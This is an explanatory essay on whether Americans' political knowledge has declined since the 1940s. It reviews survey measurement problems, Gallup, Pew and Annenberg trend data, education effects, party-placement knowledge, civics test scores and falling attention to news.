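# Has public political knowledge declined, and can democracies deliberate about AI?

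## What would show that the public knows less about politics?

Political knowledge, as surveys measure it, is the ability to correctly answer factual questions about political institutions, officeholders, parties and policies. American pollsters have tested it since the 1940s, and the scores looked poor from the start. Many people now believe that they have got worse. People cite this belief in arguments about democracy generally, and lately as a reason to keep the public out of decisions on advanced AI systems.

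Arguments about political knowledge often also involve affective polarization and deliberation. Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the opposing one. Deliberation is discussion in which people weigh evidence and hear opposing reasons before reaching a judgement. Someone can know a great deal about politics and loathe the other party, or know little and deliberate well, so a trend in hostility is not evidence of a trend in knowledge.

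A low score from a single year can't show that the public knows less about politics than it used to, though much of the evidence usually offered is of this kind. Showing a decline requires scores from different years that have the same error. Suppose a survey understates what people know by ten points. If it does so every year, the error doesn't affect comparisons between years. But if researchers change their method and the error shrinks to two points, scores will rise by eight points even if the public has learned nothing.

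### Which facts count

Barabas, Jerit and colleagues (2014), in *The Question(s) of Political Knowledge*, sort survey questions partly by how long the fact has been true. Institutional knowledge covers facts that rarely change, such as the length of a senator's term or the meaning of judicial review. Current-affairs knowledge covers facts that do change, such as who holds an office or what the unemployment rate is. (The research literature calls these "static" and "surveillance" facts.)

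Schools teach the institutions of government, while people learn about recent events mainly from the news. When Barabas and colleagues analysed more than 300 survey questions from the late 2000s, the effects of education and of news coverage varied considerably with the type of question. A fall in institutional knowledge would therefore point towards schools as the cause, and a fall in current-affairs knowledge towards the news. They also distinguish general facts about government from facts about particular policies, citing the political scientist Martin Gilens, who argued that many people with excellent general knowledge lack the specific facts that would change their minds on a policy.

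The distinction between institutional and current-affairs facts is not always clear. Which party controls the House of Representatives seems like a current-affairs question, but the answer stayed the same from 1955 to 1995. A correct answer can also become outdated overnight when an office changes hands. *Anachro-Knowledge* (2025) examines this kind of outdated knowledge about officeholders.

Nobody can draw a random sample of "all political facts", so somebody has to decide what citizens ought to know. In *Measuring Political Knowledge*, Delli Carpini and Keeter (1993) asked 111 American political scientists. The institutions and processes of government was the only one of eight topics that a majority (65%) considered essential. They then gave a 42-question test by telephone to a national sample of 610 adults and found that people who knew about one area of national politics tended to know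 about the others too. This gives some support for measuring knowledge of national politics with a handful of questions, but those questions would not cover state and local politics, knowledge of which they found to be separate.

Most of the long record comes from four American sources. The polling company Gallup regularly tested political knowledge in its early surveys. The American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey of voters, goes back to 1948, although Delli Carpini and Keeter note that it included very few knowledge questions between 1964 and 1980. The Pew Research Center has tested the public on current affairs and now relies mainly on an online panel of more than 10,000 adults. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania has run a survey on the US Constitution since 2006.

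### How the instrument changes the score

People generally score lower on recall questions, which give no list of options, than on multiple-choice questions. Gibson and Caldeira (2009), in *Knowing the Supreme Court?*, used multiple-choice questions in two national surveys and found far more knowledge of the Court than nearly all earlier surveys had.

Part of the gap came from harsh marking. For years the ANES asked people what job William Rehnquist held, and its coders marked "a justice on the Supreme Court" as wrong because they wanted "Chief Justice of the Supreme Court". Gibson and Caldeira point out that this was not his exact title either. In *Harder Than It Looks*, DeBell (2013) reviewed how the ANES coded open answers and concluded that its procedures had been neither reliable nor replicable for two decades. Unreliable coding is worse for studying trends than strict coding, because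 a consistently strict coder makes the same error each time.

Multiple-choice questions have the opposite weakness, because lucky guesses count as knowledge. If 40% of people know an answer and everybody else guesses blindly, a question with two options yields 70% correct and a question with four options yields 55%. Scores also depend on whether people may answer "don't know". Jeffery Mondak and Belinda Davis found that discouraging that reply raised the number of correct answers by 10 to 15%. Prior and Lupia (2008) cite this result in *Money, Time, and Political Knowledge* to support encouraging guesses. The argument is that bold people are more likely to guess than timid people, so scores partly measure temperament when "don't know" is an option.

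The argument against discouraging "don't know" answers is that the extra correct answers may be luck. In *An experiment on the measurement of political knowledge in surveys* (2007), people who had first chosen "don't know" then gave a best guess, and did no better than chance. The share of people who say "don't know" also indicates how confident the other respondents are. Across 161 questions from 11 surveys, *“We Don’t Know” Means “They’re Not Sure”* (2021) reports, that share accounted for about half the variation in the others' confidence. Researchers still differ in practice. Delli Carpini and Keeter told their respondents to skip what they did not know, while Prior and Lupia urged theirs to guess every time.

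Survey scores also depend on how hard people try. An interviewer may ask without warning how long a senator serves, and offer nothing for a right answer. Prior and Lupia tested how much of the public's apparent ignorance was indifference to the interview. In the weeks before the 2004 presidential election, they put 14 questions, most of them on campaign themes, to a representative online sample of 1,220 American adults. They randomly assigned respondents to four groups. The control group had one minute per question and no payment. The second group had the same time limit but was paid a dollar for each correct answer. The third had 24 hours for the whole set and no payment, and the fourth had 24 hours and was paid a dollar for each correct answer.

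The control group averaged 4.5 correct answers out of 14. Paying respondents a dollar per correct answer raised the average to 5.0, giving them extra time raised it to 5.4, and doing both raised it to 5.6. Payment alone raised the average from 3.9 to 5.2 among people who followed politics "some of the time", but did not raise it among those who hardly followed politics. Payment also widened the gaps between men and women and between white and nonwhite respondents, so ordinary surveys may understate both how much people know and how unequal their knowledge is.

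These results support Prior and Lupia's claim that standard surveys miss some of what people know. But they don't show that the public is well informed, because even people who were offered money for correct answers and had a full day to consult any source got 60% of the answers wrong.

The 24-hour groups were free to look things up, and Prior and Lupia counted this as a skill because citizens who can find a fact when they need it are better equipped than their memory suggests. Smith, Clifford and Jerit (2020) treat the same behaviour as contaminating knowledge scores. In a 2018 ANES pilot survey, 15% of respondents who had just been asked not to look up answers did so for at least one of two very obscure questions, compared with 25% of those who had not been asked. In experiments with American students, Smith and colleagues found that when people looked up answers, their knowledge scores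 were more closely related to the effort they put into the survey and less closely related to their interest in politics. Evidence from Europe is mixed. A Danish study they cite found that the usual link between education and knowledge disappeared among people who admitted to searching, while an Italian experiment that reduced searching left the link unchanged.

Both sides have a point about what citizens can do, but Smith and colleagues have the stronger argument when it comes to comparing knowledge across decades. People interviewed in 1950 could not search online for answers, so a survey that permits searching measures something that the old surveys did not.

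### The three branches of government

Every year the Annenberg researchers ask American adults to name any of the three branches of government they know. The scores have changed a great deal, although the correct answer (executive, legislative and judicial) has been the same since the eighteenth century.

| Survey | Mode | Pledge not to look answers up | Named all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Telephone | No | 38% |
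| 2016 | Telephone | No | 26% |
| 2021 | Telephone | No | 56% |
| August 2022 | Telephone | No | 47% |
| August 2022 | Online | No | 72% |
| August 2023 | Online | Yes | 66% |

The Annenberg Public Policy Center reported the low point in *Americans’ Knowledge of the Branches of Government Is Declining* (2016). The title was fair on the figures available that year, since the drop from 38% was statistically significant. Five years later the share had more than doubled, but it then fell back to 47%, according to the Center's *Americans’ Civics Knowledge Drops on First Amendment and Branches of Government* (2022). The Center credits the high scores of 2020 and 2021 to impeachments, a pandemic and a contested election, which kept the branches of government in the news. That is plausible, though the survey does not test it. Depending on the years chosen, the series can be used to show a decline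 (2011 to 2016) or a success for civic education (2016 to 2021).

The figure for 2023 was 66%, 19 points higher than the previous year's telephone result. But 2023 was also the first year in which Annenberg ran the survey only online. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Don’t Know Key Facts About U.S. Constitution, Annenberg Civics Study Finds* (2023) warns that the new figures cannot fairly be compared with those from earlier telephone surveys, and it excludes them from the historical trend. Later online surveys found 65% in 2024 and 70% in 2025, according to the center's *Americans’ Knowledge of Civics Increases, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2025).

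The warning rests on unusually good evidence. In August 2022 the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked two national samples to name the three branches of government. All three were named by 47% of telephone respondents and 72% of online respondents. The researchers suspected that people online were looking up the answer, so in mid-2023 they ran an experiment on 1,004 online respondents, described in the Center's *Mode Effects in Online Knowledge Surveys* (2023). They first asked half of the respondents to pledge not to use outside sources, and almost all agreed. In this group 63% named all three branches, compared with 72% of those who were not asked to pledge. The researchers also asked both groups when the Supreme Court decided a case about the interstate transport of wild fowl, which practically nobody could answer from memory. The correct year, 1896, was given by 8% of respondents without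 the pledge and 3% with it.

The surge disappears when only online results are compared. The share of online respondents who knew the three branches fell from 72% in 2022 to 66% in 2023. But the 2023 survey had added the pledge, which lowered the share by nine points in the experiment, so public knowledge of the branches may not have changed at all.

Searching does not account for the whole gap between telephone and internet. The online share in 2023 was still 66%, even with the pledge and after the researchers had dropped everyone who left the survey page. Some people may have searched undetected on a second device. Others may have taken time to think, with less pressure to answer quickly than on the phone. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who directs the Center, calls it an open question whether a chance to reread and reflect gives a better measure of civic knowledge than an instant answer by phone.

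Online respondents were also more likely to wrongly name the right to bear arms when asked for the rights in the First Amendment. In 2022, 9% of telephone respondents and 15% of online respondents made this mistake, and in 2023, 22% of online respondents did. The online form showed five empty boxes, and the researchers suspect that respondents filled them with any right they could think of.

### What a fair comparison needs

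A sound test of decline starts by asking the same question each time, with the same wording, answer options and marking rules. This is achievable for institutional facts but harder for current affairs, because a question can become easier or harder even when its wording stays the same. For example, naming the vice president is easier when the person in office is well known.

The samples have to be comparable too. In 2022 only 3% of the people Annenberg tried to reach by telephone took part, even with payment. Researchers can weight such a sample so that its mix of ages and education levels matches the country's, but they cannot correct for whatever else distinguishes people who take part from those who don't. Scores in a long telephone series can therefore change because different kinds of people respond, even if the questions stay the same.

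The survey mode also has to stay the same, or researchers have to run the old and new modes side by side, as Annenberg did. Even then, subtracting the 25-point gap of 2022 from every later online score would be a mistake, because Annenberg measured that gap without the pledge and there is no reason to expect it to stay constant as people's online habits change.

Comparisons over time need to account for education, because it is the strongest single predictor of political knowledge in Delli Carpini and Keeter's work and Americans now spend far longer in school than they did in the 1940s. Suppose, as an invented example, that 70% of graduates and 40% of everyone else can answer a question, and that graduates grow from 10% to 40% of the population. If each group's rate stayed the same, the overall score would rise from 43% to 52%. If the overall score is still 43%, the public as a whole knows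 as much as before, but people with a given amount of schooling know less.

Even that second finding would need careful interpretation. When few people went to college, graduates were a narrower and more privileged group, and many of them would have followed politics even without going to college. As colleges admit more of the population, the average graduate's score can fall without anyone knowing less than they would have in 1950.

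## Do Americans know less about politics than in the 1940s?

On the few questions that allow a comparison, Americans as a whole know about as much about politics as they did in the 1940s. But at a given level of schooling, people do worse on most of those questions than they once did. The best comparison stops in 1989, and the evidence since then is patchier.

People have complained about Americans' ignorance for as long as anyone has measured it. *America's Ignorant Voters*, by the sociologist Michael Schudson, cites a 1943 survey of college freshmen in which the New York Times found "a striking ignorance" of American history.

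### Fourteen old Gallup questions

Between 1945 and 1957, Gallup asked national samples fourteen factual questions about politics. Delli Carpini and Keeter (1991), in *Stability and Change in the U.S. Public's Knowledge of Politics*, repeated them in their 1989 telephone survey of 610 adults. The share of correct answers rose by 4 to 15 percentage points on eight questions and by one point on another. It fell by one point on two questions, and by 5, 9 and 10 points on the other three.

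A sample of 610 has a margin of error of about four points, and Gallup's old samples also had errors, so the smaller changes may be due to chance. The falls of 9 and 10 points are probably real, but so are the largest rises. Americans improved on eight of the fourteen questions, which would be surprising if their political knowledge had declined overall.

Schudson quotes a few results from Delli Carpini and Keeter's 1996 book, *What Americans Know about Politics and Why It Matters*. In 1945, 92% of respondents knew that a president's term lasts four years, and in 1989 96% did. The share who could name the vice president rose from 67% in 1952 to 74% in 1989. The share who could name neither of their senators was 43% in 1945 and 45% in 1989. Delli Carpini and Keeter concluded that knowledge had grown, but so slightly that "stability" was the better word.

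Delli Carpini (2005), in *An Overview of the State of Citizens' Knowledge About Politics*, offers two interpretations of this stability. Perhaps the public did well to know as much as before, since newspaper reading had declined and broadcast journalism had shrunk to sound bites. But schooling had expanded enormously over the same decades, which makes the lack of improvement a poor result. Delli Carpini and Keeter's figures favour the more pessimistic interpretation, because when they compared people with the same level of education, scores had fallen on most of the fourteen questions.

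### How more schooling can hide a decline

An invented example shows how a total can rise while every group's score falls. Suppose 10% of the public are graduates, and 80% of graduates know some fact, compared with 40% of everyone else. Overall, 44% know it. Decades later, 40% of the public are graduates, and 70% of graduates and 35% of everyone else know the fact. Both groups' scores have fallen, but the overall figure has risen to 49% because a larger share of the public is now in the higher-scoring group. Statisticians call this pattern Simpson's paradox.

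The lower group scores need not mean a real decline, because a degree has become less selective. In a variation on the earlier example, colleges expand by admitting the best-informed third of the people who would once have stayed out, 60% of whom already know the fact. If college teaches them nothing about politics, the graduates' score still falls to 65%, because the newcomers know less than earlier graduates did. The score of people without degrees falls to 30%, because the best-informed members of that group have left it.

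| Invented example | Share with a degree | Graduates who know | Others who know | Whole public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 80% | 40% | 44% |
| Both groups score lower, total rises | 40% | 70% | 35% | 49% |
| More degrees, nobody's knowledge changes | 40% | 65% | 30% | 44% |

In the last row, both groups appear to have declined steeply, although nobody has forgotten anything. If people were sorted this way, the 70% and 35% in the row above would be an improvement.

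Real colleges do not sort people so neatly, and some of the decline within groups may be genuine. But moving people between groups cannot change the total, so the total is the right measure of whether the public knows less. The group scores suggest that a year of schooling goes with less political knowledge than it used to, either because schools and colleges teach less politics or because much of the old graduate advantage came from who went to college. Delli Carpini and Keeter reanalysed some of the original Gallup data to estimate how effectively schools had passed on political information in the two periods. Researchers could also compare people at the same educational rank in their generation, such as the best-schooled tenth, instead of people with the same certificate.

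### The spread behind the average

For the 1996 book, Delli Carpini and Keeter collected more than 2,000 factual questions that pollsters had asked over about fifty years. According to Delli Carpini, more than half of respondents answered correctly on only 40% of the questions. On 25% of them, fewer than a quarter did. Most people could define a veto and knew that the Constitution guarantees trial by jury, but most could not define a primary election, give the unemployment rate or say how much of the federal budget goes to foreign aid.

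He does not think people simply learn what matters most. Voters have little reason to know the vice president's name but not their own representative's, yet this is the usual pattern. In a 1992 survey of likely voters, 86% knew the name of President Bush's dog and 15% knew that both main candidates for president supported the death penalty.

In a 1989 survey, a national sample answered an average of about half of 50 questions correctly. The best-informed 30% averaged more than 70%, and the least informed 30% averaged 25%. These differences closely follow social advantage. Older white men with family incomes above $50,000 answered 65% correctly, more than two and a half times the score of younger Black women with family incomes below $20,000. The gap between Black and white respondents was smaller in a similar 1988 survey, which Delli Carpini attributes to that survey's many questions about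 the parties.

He reports that the gaps by race, sex and class had hardly changed in forty years, but that the gap between generations seemed to have grown. If the young people of 1989 never caught up, the national average should have dropped as better-informed generations died. Some evidence on this was available by 2007.

### From 1989 to 2007

For *What Americans Know* (2007), the Pew Research Center interviewed 1,502 adults in February 2007 and repeated nine questions from around 1989, though some were only roughly comparable to the originals.

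| Respondents who could | 1989 | 2007 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the vice president | 74% | 69% | −5 |
| Name their state's governor | 74% | 66% | −8 |
| Name the president of Russia | 47% (1994) | 36% | −11 |
| Say that the US has a trade deficit | 81% | 68% | −13 |
| Say which party controls the House | 68% | 76% | +8 |
| Say that the chief justice is conservative | 30% | 37% | +7 |
| Identify Tom Foley / Nancy Pelosi | 14% | 49% | +35 |
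| Identify Richard Cheney / Robert Gates | 13% | 21% | +8 |
| Identify John Poindexter / Lewis Libby | 60% (1990) | 29% | −31 |

Five scores fell and four rose, and the average score fell by about one point. The largest changes reflect differences in news coverage more than in the public's memory. Poindexter and Libby were both former White House aides on trial, but Poindexter's trial concerned the Iran-Contra affair, a longer and far more heavily reported scandal. The trade deficit was also a bigger story in the late 1980s, when politicians were arguing about Japan.

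These questions are about current affairs, so the comparison is little evidence about knowledge of political institutions. It is evidence against the idea that cable television and the internet had made Americans much better or worse informed. Pew titled its summary *Public Knowledge of Current Affairs Little Changed by News and Information Revolutions*.

Five of the nine questions were identical in both years, and Pew Research Center found the same pattern by education on these that Delli Carpini and Keeter had found. The share of college graduates with at least four right answers fell from 80% to 74%. It fell from 59% to 51% among people with some college, and from 41% to 30% among those with no more than a high school diploma. College graduates also grew from 17% to 27% of the public, and Pew concluded that this growth kept overall scores from declining.

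That is slightly too generous. When each group's result is weighted by its share of the population, roughly 52% of the public got four or more right in 1989 and 47% in 2007. Without any growth in education, the later figure would have been about 42%, so the additional graduates offset about half of the fall on these five questions. Five is a small number of questions, and the trade deficit question had the biggest drop of the nine apart from the Libby question. The results are therefore weak evidence of a general decline, though they are not evidence of perfect stability either.

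The 2007 survey is mildly reassuring because it suggests that people pick up political facts as they get older. Among people under 30, 15% scored in the top third of the public, compared with 35% of those aged 30 to 49 and 47% of those aged 50 to 64. The middle group matched the national figure, though many of its members had been among the poorly informed young people of 1989. One survey can't, however, separate the effect of age from that of generation.

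### Scattered evidence since 2007

The fourteen Gallup questions seem not to have been asked together since 1989, so single questions have to replace them. The best is whether people can name the vice president. Gallup's *How Many Americans Know U.S. History?* reported that 31% of adults could not name Dick Cheney in 2003, matching the 69% who could in Pew's survey four years later. The highest figure, 85% for Joe Biden, comes from Pew Research Center's *What Voters Know about Campaign 2012* (2012). It is comparable with the others only if respondents had to recall his name, because people do better when they can choose from a list. In 2007, Pew had found that 36% could name Vladimir Putin as Russia's president from memory, while 60% could pick him from a list.

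By contrast, the share of respondents who knew which party controlled the House of Representatives fell from 76% in 2007 to 40% in Pew Research Center's 2012 survey. It was 38% in an Annenberg poll covered by The Washington Times (2014) and "a little over half" in results from the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2024).

The fall is too large to be explained by sampling error. It may have happened partly because the fact had become harder to know. In 2007 the Democrats had just won both chambers of Congress in a heavily reported election, while in 2012, 2014 and 2024 one party held the House and the other the Senate. Someone who vaguely remembered which party had "won Congress" would have been right in 2007 but could easily have been wrong in the later years.

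Knowledge of political institutions does not appear to have declined steadily in either of two telephone survey series that begin in 2007 (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2020). The share of Americans who knew that Congress needs a two-thirds vote to override a presidential veto was 54% in 2007, 53% in 2019 and 47% in 2020. The share who knew that a 5–4 Supreme Court ruling is binding law rose from 45% in 2007 to 59% in 2019, then fell to 54% in 2020. The Center reworded one of the wrong answer choices in the Supreme Court question before 2018, so it includes the older results for comparison only.

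In Annenberg's newer online series, the share of adults who could name all three branches of government rose from 65% in 2024 to 70% in 2025, then returned to 65% in 2026. Rozansky (2026), in *A Third of Americans Cannot Name the Three Branches of Government*, notes that the latest fall is not statistically significant. That title would also have been accurate in 2024. The 2025 figure had a margin of error of 3.5 points (Annenberg Public Policy Center, *Constitution Day Survey 2025*, 2025), and the 2026 survey was smaller, with 1,034 respondents compared with 1,699.

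The same surveys ask people to name the rights in the First Amendment. The share naming freedom of speech, the best known, rose from 74% to 79% and then fell to 73%, and here the drop in 2026 is significant. The other four rights showed no significant change in 2026, when 43% named freedom of religion and 12% named the right to petition the government. Three years of results that rise and then return to about where they began do not show a trend.

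### Where the parties stand

Americans have clearly become better at one kind of political knowledge, identifying where the parties stand. This learning began decades ago and followed changes in the parties themselves. Delli Carpini reports that in 1956 and 1960, about 20% of respondents thought the Democrats were more liberal than the Republicans on federal aid to minorities, and about as many thought the reverse. The even split was reasonable, because Republicans had often championed the early civil rights bills. In 1964 and 1968, after the Democrats had taken up civil rights and the Republicans had moved away, between 50 and 60% said the Democrats were more liberal. On women's role in society, the share of the public who placed the Democrats to the left rose from about a third in 1972 and 1976 to around 60% in 1980 and 1984, after the Republicans had dropped their support for the Equal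 Rights Amendment.

*Party Placement Knowledge and the Nature of Mass Belief Systems* (Turney, 2021) uses ANES surveys from 1972 to 2016 to track whether Americans know where the parties stand on issues. The survey asks people to place the parties and their presidential candidates on a scale for each issue, such as whether the government should provide health insurance. Turney counted an answer as correct if it placed the Republican at least one point more conservative than the Democrat. Placing both at the same point, or saying "don't know", counted as wrong.

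| Share of placements correct | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Party or candidate, all issues asked | 39% (1972–76) | 69% (2012–16) |
| Party and candidate both right on an issue | 26% (1972) | 59% (2012) |
| The same four placements each time | 48% (1972) | 70% (2012) |

The four repeated placements are the fairest test, because the ANES changed its list of issues over the years and might have drifted towards easy ones. The rise on these four is smaller than on the full list, but still large. The share of people who got all the placements right went from 20% to 55%, and someone guessing would get all four right only about one time in a hundred. The average score on the four also rose among the quarter of respondents with the least general political knowledge, from 22% to 46%. But people who leaned towards neither party gained very little.

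Turney also considered whether the people in the sample had changed. ANES response rates were above 70% as late as the 1990s and fell to 38% in 2012, and people who enjoy politics are probably more willing to sit through a long political interview. He reasoned that if this had inflated the results, scores for general political knowledge should have risen too. He built a general scale from questions the survey had repeated since 1992 and found that scores had barely changed.

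The argument is reasonable, but the scale is a crude measure of knowledge. Only three of its eleven points come from factual questions (the majority party in each chamber and the identity of the Speaker), and the other eight are interviewers' ratings of how knowledgeable and intelligent the respondent seemed. Even though scores have stayed flat, the public as a whole may know slightly less than it did if the people who still agree to take part are more interested in politics than the average respondent was in 1992.

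Even allowing for some of this, the growth in knowledge of party positions is too large and widespread to dismiss. Turney thinks the likely cause is that the parties' leaders moved further apart, making their positions easier to distinguish. People have learned something true about politics, but not necessarily by paying more attention.

### Civics scores in schools

Falling civics scores in schools could be an early sign of a decline among adults. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test, has covered civics in the eighth grade, when pupils are about 13, since 1998. The average score fell for the first time in 2022, to two points below its 2018 level on a scale of 0 to 300. The education news site K-12 Dive gives the rounded averages as 153 in 2018 and 150 in 2022. The share of pupils below Basic, the lowest achievement level, rose by three percentage points.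 Only 22% reached Proficient, according to the National Assessment Governing Board's *Eighth-Grade Scores Decline in Civics and U.S. History*.

The 2022 average was nevertheless not statistically different from the 1998 average. Changes in the mix of pupils complicate this comparison too, though in the opposite direction from the changes among adults. Hispanic pupils scored 14 points higher in 2022 than in 1998, and white pupils scored about the same. The overall average did not rise, probably because Hispanic pupils, who still score lower on average, made up a larger share of pupils in 2022.

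So the test gives no sign of a long decline in what American schools teach about government. But it covers only one age group, and it began half a century after Gallup's first questions. *The National Civics Test Is Getting an Update* (Sparks, 2026) reports that the test will soon get its first update in 30 years. Unless some pupils take the old version when the new one is introduced, it may become impossible to tell whether later scores continue the decline seen in 2022.

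### Other democracies

Delli Carpini describes good data comparing the United States with other countries as sparse, especially on domestic politics. Most of what he could find suggests that Americans know somewhat less than people in similar countries. In 1994 the Times Mirror Center asked people in eight countries five questions about world affairs, and 37% of Americans got all five wrong. The Center tabulated average scores for seven of the countries, and the American average was the second lowest, ahead of only Spain's. Schudson reports that in the same survey 58% of Germans could identify Boutros Boutros-Ghali, then secretary-general of the United Nations, compared with 32% of the French, 22% of the British and 13% of Americans.

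The gap looks even wider in a study of what people knew about their own national legislature. Americans averaged fewer than 3 correct answers out of 10, the British more than 6 out of 10, and Canadians 9.8 out of 11. But the researchers asked different questions in each country, so the scores can't be compared exactly.

On some topics Americans did as well as or better than people in the other countries surveyed. In 1986, 99% of Americans could name their own head of state, the same share as in France and a larger share than in Britain, West Germany or Italy. In a five-nation survey published in 1963, Americans and Germans were considerably more likely than the English, Italians or Mexicans to name four or more party leaders.

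Schudson argues that low American scores owe much to the country's political system. Americans elect more officials than voters in any European country, at more levels of government, and their parties are less disciplined, so voters learn less about a candidate from a party label. He suspects that if well-informed Germans or Britons moved to the United States and brought their schools and newspapers with them, they would know as little as Americans within a generation. Nobody has tested this, but if he is right, it would help explain why American scores were both low and stable.

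These international surveys all date from 1994 or earlier, and each compares countries at a single moment, so they cannot show whether the British or the Germans know less about politics than they once did. The American record cannot show this either.

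## Do people follow the news less than they used to?

Americans follow the news less closely than they did ten years ago, and interest in news has dropped in many other countries. Interest in politics has changed much less, at least over the past half century. There is no sign yet that the fall in attention has lowered political knowledge across the public, though few surveys could have detected such an effect.

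Someone can care about politics but avoid the news because it is depressing, or see plenty of news but remember little of it. Interest, exposure and retention therefore need separate evidence. The economist Andrea Prat (2025) similarly distinguishes between the distribution, consumption and "absorption" of news, and notes that data on absorption have been scarce.

### Interest in politics

Since 1952, the ANES has asked Americans about their interest in the current campaign, and Gallup has asked how much thought they have given to the presidential election. In April 2024, 71% answered "quite a lot", according to Gallup's *Thought Given to Election Portends High Turnout in U.S.* That was about the same as at similar points in the 2008 and 2020 campaigns and higher than in 2000, 2004 and 2012.

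By contrast, an NBC News poll covered that month by The Washington Times (2024) found that 64% of registered voters had a high level of interest in the election, down 13 points from 2020 and 10 points from 2008. Both polls could be right, since voters may think hard about a contest they aren't looking forward to. Low interest in one campaign also doesn't establish a long-term decline.

Close attention to political news rises and falls with the electoral calendar. Gallup found that 27% of Americans followed news about national politics "very closely" in 1996 and 42% did in 2020. The figure peaked at 43% in 2008 and was back to 32% by September 2023, according to *U.S. Attention to Political News Slips Back to Typical Levels*. The fairest comparison is between years at the same point in the cycle. In the years before presidential elections, the figure rose from 28% in 2003 to 35% in 2011, and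 in the next three such years it was 31 or 32%. Americans therefore said they followed politics slightly more closely in 2023 than in 2003, even though newspaper reading had been declining for decades.

Interest in politics has been similarly stable in other countries. Markus Prior, a political scientist at Princeton, told the university's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2022) that it had been "remarkably constant" for half a century in the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. Individuals' interest seldom changes much either. Prior analysed 11 surveys that interviewed the same people repeatedly, in four countries over 40 years, and found that only one event, the reunification of Germany, clearly disturbed their interest.

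Interest in politics may have declined slightly in Britain. In Ipsos' *Interest in Politics 1973*, a compilation of polls, 60% of people said they were very or fairly interested in politics in both 1973 and 1991. The figure was about the same in the weeks before the general elections of 1997, 2001 and 2005, but in polls taken between elections from 2003 to 2008, it ranged from 50% to 56%.

### Attention to the news

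The recent decline in the United States is clearest in surveys by the Pew Research Center. In 2016, 51% of adults said they followed the news all or most of the time. *Americans are following the news less closely than they used to* (Forman-Katz, 2025) reports that this share had fallen to 36% by August 2025, when Pew surveyed 5,153 people. It fell from 27% to 15% among adults under 30, and from 75% to 62% among those aged 65 and over. The drop was larger among Republicans (from 57% to 36%) than among Democrats (from 49% to 39%).

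Pew's figure fell by 15 points between 2016 and 2025. Some of that fall may be because 2016 was a presidential election year and 2025 was not, but election years usually raise Gallup's figures by less than 10 points. Gallup found no such fall between 2015 and 2023, perhaps because it asks only about national politics, while Pew asks about news of every kind.

Small differences between such surveys deserve little weight. Pew Research Center's *Cross-Sectional Engagement Survey* (2026) compared two national samples that were asked the same question in the second half of 2025. In the sample that could answer on paper, online or by phone, 27% followed national news very closely and 24% followed local news very closely. In Pew's regular panel, which answers mostly online, the figures were 22% and 15%.

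Interest in news has also fallen abroad. The Reuters Institute's *Digital news report 2026* (2026) uses online surveys by the polling company YouGov of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. *Publishing trends for 2026* (Tobitt, 2026) gives the main figures. The share of people who were extremely or very interested in news fell from 59% to just under 46% in five years. It fell from 70% to 37% in Britain between 2015 and 2026, and from 67% to 48% in the United States. The share who sometimes or often avoid the news rose from 29% in 2017 to 42%, though it did not rise in the past year. The five-year comparison probably exaggerates the trend because it starts near the peak of the pandemic, when people had unusual reasons to follow the news. The British fall is too large and began too early for the pandemic to explain it.

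The same report shows that social media and video platforms have overtaken television and publishers' own websites as sources of news, because use of the other two fell. Between 2021 and 2026, the share of people getting news from television fell from 64% to 52%, and the share using news websites and apps fell from 63% to 51%. The share using social media and video platforms for news changed little, from 56% to 54%.

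AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) has the longest recent American series that tracks sources of information separately. AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the survey organisation NORC, conducted the surveys, and the nonprofit USAFacts paid for them. In each survey, just over 1,000 adults reported how often they got information about the government from various sources.

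| At least once a day from | Oct 2019 | Sept 2020 | Aug 2024 | Aug 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local TV news | 52% | 44% | 38% | 34% |
| National TV networks | 50% | 42% | 36% | 35% |
| Cable news | 47% | 40% | 31% | 28% |
| Local newspapers | 23% | 16% | 15% | 18% |
| Social media | 54% | 37% | 40% | 42% |
| YouTube and similar sites | not asked | 19% | 27% | 31% |
| AI chatbots | not asked | not asked | 6% | 11% |

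Oddly, daily use of almost every news source fell between 2019 and 2020, during a pandemic and an election campaign, while the share following politics very closely in Gallup's polls rose from 32% to 42%. Both sets of figures could be accurate, but a 17-point drop in social media use within a year is hard to believe, so the changes since 2020 are safer evidence. Over those six years, daily use of television fell by between 7 and 12 points, and daily use of online video rose by 12.

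The topics people follow have changed less than where they get their news. The share of people following information about health care extremely or very closely was 49% in 2019 and 46% in 2026. For elections and politics, the share fell from 52% in 2024 to 41% in 2026, but the 2024 survey took place during a presidential campaign.

Chatbots are still a minor source of news. Tobitt reports that weekly use for news rose from 7% to 10% across the 48 markets in a year, but stayed at 6% in the United States and 4% in Britain. AP-NORC's American figure is higher, probably because it asked about getting information about the government, which includes things that aren't really news, such as looking up how to renew a passport.

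Trust has fallen alongside attention. Across the 48 markets, 37% of people trust most news most of the time, the lowest share since the Reuters Institute began measuring in 2015. Trust fell in 29 of the 48, according to the University of Oxford. In Gallup's much longer American series, 28% had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in newspapers, television and radio in 2025, down from 40% in 2020, according to KTVU's *Americans' trust in media plunges to new low of 28%, data suggests* (2025). The 1972 figure was 68%, the sum of two shares given in NewsBusters' *Public Trust in News Media Drops to Another New Low* (2025), an article on a conservative site that campaigns against media bias.

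Yet trust in particular sources has barely changed in AP-NORC's polls. The share of people with a lot of trust in what national TV networks report about the government was 25% in 2019 and 22% in 2026, a change within the margin of error. When people say they distrust "the media", they may be thinking of outlets they don't follow themselves.

### How choice can widen the gap

Pew found in 2007 that average knowledge of current affairs was about the same as in 1989, despite the spread of cable television and the internet. Prior's *News vs. Entertainment* had offered an explanation in 2005. In the 1960s and 1970s, American viewers had few channels, and the networks all showed news in the early evening. People tended to decide to watch television first and then pick whatever they disliked least. In one study from the early 1970s, 40% of respondents said they watched programmes because the set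 was already on that channel or because somebody else wanted to see them. At dinner time they often ended up watching the news, so even people who wanted entertainment learned some basic political facts.

Cable gave these viewers something else to watch at that hour, and many of them stopped watching the news. People who liked news could now watch it all day, and they learned more. Because one group learned more and the other learned less, average knowledge could stay about the same while the gap between them widened.

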